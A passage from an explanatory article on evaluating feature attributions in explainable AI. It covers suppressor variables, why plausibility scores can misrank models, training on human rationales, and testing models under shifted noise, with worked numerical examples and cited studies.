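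| Correlation with the model's output | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Direction of the feature's effect on the output | Always the same | Always the same | Depends on the other switch |

The shortcut differs from the other two in its marginal association and its correlation with the output. However, a real signal that people don't know about would give the same results as a shortcut. To distinguish them, researchers need data from elsewhere, where removing a real signal should still raise the error. On pictures where the tag is equally common with and without horses, retraining the model without the tag instead lowers its error rate from 17.5 to 13.2 percent.

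The suppressor and the light switch give the same pattern on all five tests, so we need the direction of the effect to tell them apart. Raising x₂ always lowers the output, whereas flipping a switch turns the light on or off depending on the other switch. Direction doesn't identify every suppressor, though, because the key in the cipher example also reverses its effect.

The second test can't prove that an association is exactly zero. With 10,000 examples, the margin of error for a correlation near zero is about 0.02, so researchers should decide in advance how small a correlation must be to treat it as zero.

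Real models also cancel noise imperfectly, so the output may stay somewhat correlated with a suppressor. It helps to retrain the model without the feature and calculate the same correlation again. If the correlation is clearly weaker in the model that has the feature, the difference points to suppression, even if the weaker correlation isn't zero.

The result of the first test can depend on how researchers change the feature. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that any two of three common faithfulness measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. They argue that researchers should justify their choice of measure by what the explanation is for. To identify suppressors, researchers should try several realistic replacement values and check that the conclusion stays the same.

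### Where the tests fail for single pixels and words

Changing a single pixel usually has little effect on the model's output. If researchers retrain the model without that pixel, neighbouring pixels can take its place, as the remaining sensors did in the example with ten noise sensors.

Changing many pixels creates other problems. In *EvalAttAI*, Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) point out that replacing pixels with a fixed colour creates sharp contrasts that the model never saw in training. Retraining avoids this but produces a different model from the one the attribution describes. They propose adding a faint copy of the attribution map to the picture and measuring how much the accuracy drops. This avoids unnatural patches, but it favours plain gradients, because the gradient is by definition the direction in which a small change affects the output most. It also tests a whole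 map at once, so it can't show the role of any single feature.

The association tests are also hard to apply to pixels. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, and even if none were related to the target, testing each one at the usual 5 percent significance level would flag about 2,500. Conditional association is even harder to test directly, because no two photographs have the same values for all the other pixels. Researchers would have to use a second model to estimate what each pixel adds.

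The main difficulties with words are rarity and grammar. If a word appears in 20 film reviews and half are positive, the true share of positive reviews among all those containing the word could be from about 30 to 70 percent. Deleting a word such as "not" also changes the meaning of the words around it, so the first test would measure the effect on the whole phrase.

It is therefore better to test larger features, such as background brightness, scanner type or document length. Researchers should choose these features before looking at the attributions, and should remove together all the pixels or words that carry the same information. With a random sample of 400 disagreements, they could estimate a share of 10 percent to within about 3 percentage points.

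They would also need to check the human judgments by asking new annotators two questions about each feature. The first is whether the feature is evidence for the label, which would reveal features that the original annotators overlooked. The second is whether someone would need the feature to interpret the rest of the evidence. A doctor asked about breakfast would answer no to the first question and yes to the second.

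## What follows for scoring models by plausible explanations

Suppose a hospital must choose between two models for the two-feature Gaussian problem. One uses only x₁, and the other also uses x₂ to cancel noise, with the optimal weights of 1 on x₁ and −1.012 on x₂. An expert has marked x₁ as the only relevant feature, and the hospital scores each model by the share of its total absolute weight that falls on x₁.

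| Model | Share of weight on x₁ | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ only | 1.00 | 13.2% |
| Best model | 0.50 | 3.1% |

The score ranks the models in the wrong order, because the highest-scoring model makes four times as many mistakes. Rescaling both features to the same spread raises the most accurate model's score to 0.65, which doesn't change the order. The score also doesn't distinguish a helpful correction from a harmful one. A model with weights of 1 and +1.012 would also score 0.50, although it adds noise instead of removing it and misclassifies 25.6 percent of cases.

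### If the noise changes after training

The expert could still have a point. The best model's correction relies on the correlation c between the two noise terms, and that correlation may be different in next year's data. Suppose it changes to c′ while everything else stays the same. The model keeps its old weights, so the noise in its output is n₁ − (c·s₁/s₂)·n₂, with variance

s₁² − 2cc′·s₁² + c²·s₁² = s₁²(1 − 2cc′ + c²)

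The first term is the noise in x₁, the second is the noise the correction removes, and the third is the noise x₂ adds. The x₁-only model always has a noise variance of s₁², so if c is positive, the best model has less noise only when 2cc′ is greater than c², or when c′ is more than half of c. With a training correlation of 0.8, the best model loses its advantage when c′ falls to 0.4.

The threshold is one half because omitting a correction does exactly as much harm as making it twice as large as it should be. At a correlation of 0.4, the right weight on x₂ would be −0.506. One model gives x₂ no weight and the other gives it twice the right weight, so their errors are equal in size and opposite in direction.

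The error rate is the probability that Gaussian noise with this variance outweighs the signal, which has size 1. The table also includes a compromise model that makes half the correction.

| Noise correlation in the new data | x₁ only | Best model in training | Half the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (as in training) | 13.2% | 3.1% | 6.1% |
| 0.6 | 13.2% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| 0.4 | 13.2% | 13.2% | 11.1% |
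| 0 | 13.2% | 19.1% | 15.0% |
| −0.8 | 13.2% | 25.6% | 20.2% |

So the plausibility score contains some information. The three models score 1.00, 0.50 and 0.66, which is the right order if the noise terms are no longer correlated. But the hospital would need a strong reason to expect that. If the correlation will either stay at 0.8 or vanish, the x₁-only model is the better choice only if the chance of its vanishing is above 63 percent.

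The same calculation gives a different result for a shortcut. In the earlier example of a tag on horse pictures, using the tag lowered the error rate by 3.7 points in training and raised it by 4.3 points once the tag was unrelated to horses. The model without the tag is therefore the better choice if the chance of such a change is above 46 percent. That chance is probably higher than in the breakfast example, since a tag depends on who supplied the pictures, whereas breakfast raises blood glucose in every clinic. Both examples are made up, so the percentages matter less than the method. It is reasonable to distrust an odd feature when its relationship to other variables is likely to change and the model gains little from it in the meantime.

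### Scoring a model or scoring an attribution method

Researchers use plausibility scores to compare models by applying one attribution method to all of them, as the hospital did, or to compare attribution methods by applying them all to one model. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, a review of the literature on evaluating explanations, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) point out that researchers can't tell a faulty model from a faulty method just by looking at an explanation.

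The two-feature problem shows how much the answer depends on the combination. Each number below is x₁'s share of the attribution.

| Model | Gradient | Activation pattern |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ only | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Best model | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A researcher who compared the two methods on the best model would prefer the activation pattern, but on the x₁-only model they would prefer the gradient. If they instead compared the two models, they would prefer the x₁-only model when using the gradient and the best model when using the activation pattern.

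Plausibility has a further weakness as a way to compare methods. A "method" that always answered "x₁" without examining the model would score 1.00 in both rows. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications that introduce ways of evaluating explanations. In *Unifying VXAI*, they warn that trivial baselines, such as marking the centre of every image, can do well when human annotations serve as the right answer. The prior knowledge behind such scores is, as Wang and Wang put it, independent of the model, so an annotator's marks would be the same whatever model the researchers had trained.

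To test an attribution method fairly, researchers need a model whose workings they already know. In the model that uses only x₁, for example, any credit the method gives to x₂ is wrong. A low plausibility score for a model, by contrast, can at least be a reason to look at that model more closely.

### The case against plausibility as a criterion

Plausibility is popular despite these problems. Of 181 papers that introduced an explanation method between 2014 and 2020 and evaluated it quantitatively, 68 used plausibility, more than any other criterion, according to *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023), where "XAI" stands for explainable AI. The paper recommends against using plausibility to evaluate or optimise explanation methods.

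The paper's main concern is misleading explanations, which it defines as plausible explanations of wrong predictions. Suppose a doctor is right in 80 percent of cases and a model in 90 percent. The doctor accepts the model's suggestion when the explanation is convincing, which happens 70 percent of the time, and otherwise relies on their own judgment. If the explanations are equally convincing for right and wrong suggestions, the pair is right in 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 80 = 87 percent of cases, less than the 90 percent the doctor would get by accepting every suggestion. The paper proves that, in general, the team can't outperform its better member if plausibility is independent of whether the model is right.

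If the doctor instead accepts 95 percent of the right suggestions and only 40 percent of the wrong ones, the pair is right in about 94 percent of cases, provided the doctor's own judgment is equally good whether the suggestion is right or wrong. Plausible explanations help a team when they accompany correct predictions, and the paper accepts plausibility as an intermediate step towards that goal.

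Scoring models by the plausibility of their explanations can penalize them for using suppressors correctly. In the earlier example, integrated gradients assigned 80 percent of the credit to x₂, which looked implausible, but the correction from x₂ had raised the probability of the predicted answer from 62 to 99.9 percent. A doctor who accepted only predictions with plausible explanations would have rejected one that was almost certainly right.

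The paper also argues, less convincingly, that plausibility can't indicate faithfulness, because the two are independent in its causal diagram once the explanation is fixed. But both scores depend on the explanation, so they can still rise and fall together from one explanation to the next. Experiments are needed to show whether they do, and the answer probably varies by task.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, object on ethical grounds. People who ask for an explanation want to understand how the model reached its decision, whether or not the decision was right. A system built to give plausible explanations is designed to persuade them instead. When the model is wrong, a persuasive explanation makes the error closer to deception.

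In one hypothetical example, a two-part model classifies film reviews. The first part selects words and the second classifies the review from those words alone, so the selected words seem to be a faithful explanation. A reviewer enjoyed a film about Iran and was disappointed only that it was short. If reviews that mention Iran tend to be negative in the training data, the first part may classify the review as negative because it mentions Iran. But since it has learned to imitate human rationales, it passes on the word "disappointed". The reader sees an understandable mistake instead of a prejudice. Training a model to imitate human rationales could hide a suppressor just as easily.

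Haufe and colleagues add that experts can reject a correct explanation because the model has found a pattern that nobody knows about yet. They also warn that attribution methods may highlight a suppressor in study after study, because its relationship to the other features is stable, until people come to believe that it is evidence about the target. Its plausibility score would then rise even though it still has no association with the target. They don't dismiss human knowledge, but they put agreement with it in the last of six steps for developing an explanation method, after defining what the explanation is for and testing whether it is correct.

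### The case for plausibility

*Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) calls plausibility a necessary condition for every purpose of explanation. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) gives a reason: an explanation has to be intelligible to be useful, and people make sense of new information by relating it to what they already find plausible. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) suggests that users may gain more from familiar patterns of reasoning than from complete algorithmic detail.

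In the critics' counterexample, a model classifies a picture as a bee, but the heat map highlights something other than the insect. Viewers can't tell from the heat map alone what the model used. If a caption adds that the highlighted regions are flowers, they understand the decision at once, even though they would not have marked the flowers themselves. Likewise, a doctor puzzled to see breakfast in the explanation of a diabetes prediction may need only a sentence about how food affects the test.

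Formal frameworks for evaluation also include plausibility. Dembinsky and colleagues list it among seven qualities of a good explanation, and 12 of the 41 groups of metrics in their review measure it. They recommend fidelity, or faithfulness, as the most critical quality when in doubt, and they warn that a truthful explanation of an implausible model will score low on plausibility. One practical argument for plausibility scores is that they are better than the usual alternative of showing examples, because they cover the whole test set. According to Nauta and colleagues, a third of the papers that introduced an explanation method evaluated it only with examples, which the authors may have picked because they looked good.

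Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainability*, go further and test plausibility before fidelity. They work at the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, and they propose four tests for explanations in medical AI:

1. Consistency: similar images should get similar explanations.
2. Plausibility: the explanation should match what experts marked.
3. Fidelity: it should reflect how the model works.
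4. Usefulness: it should help medical professionals with their task.

The order is meant to save effort, because only explanations that pass the first three tests go on to a study with medical professionals. Lago and colleagues argue that an implausible explanation may lack meaningful insight regardless of its connection to the model. They tried the first three tests on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained a lesion in a known place. The explanation method Ablation CAM did better than another, Eigen CAM, on both plausibility and fidelity.

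This order works well for rejecting a poor method when the model is known to rely on the lesion, but it is risky when the model itself is in question. Lago and colleagues give the example of a flawed classifier that uses patient information in the background to separate sick patients from healthy ones. An accurate explanation would highlight the background and get a low plausibility score. If evaluators dropped it at that stage, they would lose the evidence of the flaw. They would lose an accurate explanation of a suppressor in the same way. Under the framework, evaluators assess plausibility and fidelity independently, with no pass marks, so they could keep the order and still test the fidelity of explanations with low plausibility scores.

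### Training models to match human rationales

Researchers can train models to produce plausible attributions, usually by penalising importance that falls outside the human rationale. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) describes such training as an emerging approach that helps models learn "for the right reasons". In the two-feature problem, a penalty on the weight of x₂ would shrink the best model's noise correction towards half its size and eventually towards none. Its plausibility score would rise from 0.50 to 1.00, and its error rate from 3.1 to 13.2 percent. If real models rely heavily on features outside the human rationale to cancel noise, this training should make them noticeably less accurate on familiar data.

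Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Learning from the Right Regions*, did not find this with chest X-rays. They used 15,000 images in which radiologists had drawn boxes around 14 kinds of abnormality. For each abnormality in an image, they penalised the share of the strongest Grad-CAM importance that fell outside that abnormality's boxes. The table compares ordinary training with training under the strongest penalty. Average precision measures how well a model ranks images with an abnormality above those without it, and a perfect score is 1.

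| Model | Share of importance inside the boxes | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B1 | 0.140 → 0.625 | 0.635 → 0.669 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.052 → 0.551 | 0.506 → 0.575 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.060 → 0.403 | 0.539 → 0.535 |
| Swin-B | 0.095 → 0.570 | 0.621 → 0.666 |

The maps changed a lot, while precision improved for three models and barely changed for the fourth. Faruqui and Dubey trained each version only once, so chance may explain part of the difference in precision, but there is no sign of a large drop.

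One explanation is that these models gained little from cancelling noise with distant parts of the image. Another is that the training changed the maps more than it changed the information the models used. In the late layer that Grad-CAM uses, each position already combines information from a wide area. If the first layer of a network for the two-feature problem calculated x₁ − 1.012·x₂ and stored the result in x₁'s place, a map drawn from the second layer would attribute the output entirely to x₁, and the error rate would still be 3.1 percent.

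Faruqui and Dubey used Grad-CAM both to train the models and to score them, and they caution that better alignment is not direct evidence of faithfulness. Dembinsky and colleagues raise the general problem, known as Goodhart's law, that a measure people optimise for may stop being reliable. Faruqui and Dubey's test images also came from the same collection as the training images, so the experiment can't show whether the new models would handle a different hospital's noise better.

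*CAMAL* (2026), which uses outlines of objects to guide a model's attention, had similar results. It reports consistently better alignment, but more modest gains in task performance that depend on context.

For text, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, trained four language models to attend to words that people had marked. They used 14 versions of six tasks, including recognising hate speech, judging film reviews and finding names. The training improved results, averaged over three runs, in 27 of the 56 combinations of model and task version, or about half.

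The most encouraging result came from the task of recognising whether a sentence contains an argument. With human marks, BERT's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose by 14 percent on topics absent from the training data, compared with 1 percent on familiar topics. The marks apparently steered BERT away from relying on the vocabulary of particular topics, which would explain the larger gain on unfamiliar topics. But the other three models did not benefit on new topics. Kamp and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Ferreira and colleagues, which found that guidance from rationales does not necessarily help on unfamiliar data.

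They also measured how a model's confidence in the right answer changed when it was given only the marked words. BERT tended to become less confident and ModernBERT more confident. The unmarked words can therefore help one model and hinder another, which may partly explain why the same training has such uneven effects. The comparison doesn't show whether the helpful words cancel noise, supply evidence that annotators missed or simply make the sentence grammatical.

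Rationales have mixed effects even when researchers use them only as extra training material. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* that training on rationales sometimes made language models perform worse and sometimes made them more reliable, depending on the task's difficulty.

These experiments don't support a general rule that matching human rationales makes models better or worse. Anyone who tries matching them should compare the new model with the old one on data from a different source, where losing a shortcut helps performance but losing a useful correction hurts it.

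### Asking people a better question

The hospital's score went wrong partly because the hospital asked the expert only for evidence. If it had also asked what was needed to interpret that evidence, as suggested earlier for annotators, the expert might have marked x₂ as well. Both models would then have scored 1.00, and the hospital could have chosen between them by their error rates.

Lago and colleagues suggest something close to this for mammograms. They would count surrounding anatomy and other context as indirect evidence, in addition to the lesion, and they propose using eye tracking to find out where radiologists look. With eye tracking, radiologists don't have to name every region they use, but the recordings don't show whether a glance at nearby tissue was a comparison, a search for a second lesion or a distraction.

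Marking more generously may have other benefits. In Kamp and colleagues' hate speech task, training on every word that any annotator marked mostly worked better than training on only the words that all of them marked. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) recommends accepting several valid explanations when a task is ambiguous, and considering the judges' expertise. A cardiologist might mark a patient's age as necessary for interpreting blood pressure when a layperson would not.

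A longer list of approved features also allows more shortcuts. Suppose the sick patients in a training set happened to come from a hospital with older patients. A model could use age to correct blood pressure or treat old age as a sign of the disease, and it would get credit for using age either way. People also can't list features whose role they don't know, which limits this approach for the pixels of a photograph.

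### Reporting what each feature does

An explanation could state each feature's role along with its score. According to Haufe and colleagues, most attribution methods try to identify which features a model uses, but not how or why. A fuller report for the glucose model might read: "The model uses breakfast to correct the glucose reading. Breakfast is not itself a sign of diabetes, but without that correction the error rate would rise from 1.5 to 5 percent." A doctor could check that statement against medical knowledge, but could hardly do the same with a score of 46 points for breakfast.

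The diagnostic tests described earlier would supply most of the information for such a report, but they require the training data and may require a causal diagram to distinguish a suppressor from other features that matter only in combination. Longer explanations also take more time to read. Lago and colleagues cite an experiment in which people took 140 percent longer to answer questions with a structured explanation than with an ordinary heat map. An interactive version of the same explanation made them faster and more accurate, so the report's design matters as well as its content.

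Another option is to keep the plausibility score but calculate it from activation patterns. In the two-feature problem, this ranks the models correctly, giving 1.00 to the best model and 0.78 to the x₁-only model. The score would still penalize a model that uses a shortcut, because the model's output is correlated with the shortcut. PatternLocal extends the idea to single predictions of non-linear models, within the limits described earlier.

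However, the pattern gives no credit to either input of an exclusive-or, and it penalises real signals that experts don't know about. The best model also gets a perfect score on the training data, even if its correction might easily fail on other data.

### Testing models under changed noise

The hospital can test for that failure directly. If it has labelled cases from another clinic or another type of sensor, it can compare the models' error rates on them. If it has none, it can alter its existing data, for example by shuffling x₂ among the cases. This reproduces the row of the earlier table where the correlation is zero, though some of the shuffled cases may be unrealistic.

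The hospital can also run a simpler check on new data without knowing the diagnoses. In the training data, the best model's output is uncorrelated with x₂. If the noise correlation drops to zero, the model still subtracts its correction, which no longer cancels any noise, and its output then has a correlation of −0.47 with x₂.

The hospital can also find the break-even point without labels. The correction reduces the noise if the output's covariance with x₂ is smaller in absolute value than x₁'s covariance with x₂. At a noise correlation of 0.6, the two covariances are −0.13 and 0.38, so the hospital should keep the correction. At 0.4 they are −0.25 and 0.25, and the correction makes no difference. This rule assumes a linear model and a suppressor still unrelated to the target. If x₂ had become a sign of the disease in the new clinic, only labelled cases would reveal it.

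The hospital could then choose the model with the lowest error rate over the range of conditions it expects. If it expected the correlation to stay above 0.6, it would choose the best model. If it thought a fall to 0.4 was likely, a model with half the correction would be safer. Unlike a plausibility score, this comparison counts both the benefit of a correction and its possible harm. It also penalises models that rely on shortcuts, since their error rates rise when the shortcut's link to the target disappears.

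Such tests cover only the changes that somebody thought of, but an implausible attribution can suggest others. For example, a clinic that sees a high attribution score for breakfast has a reason to check the model on readings from any new glucose test before using it with that test.
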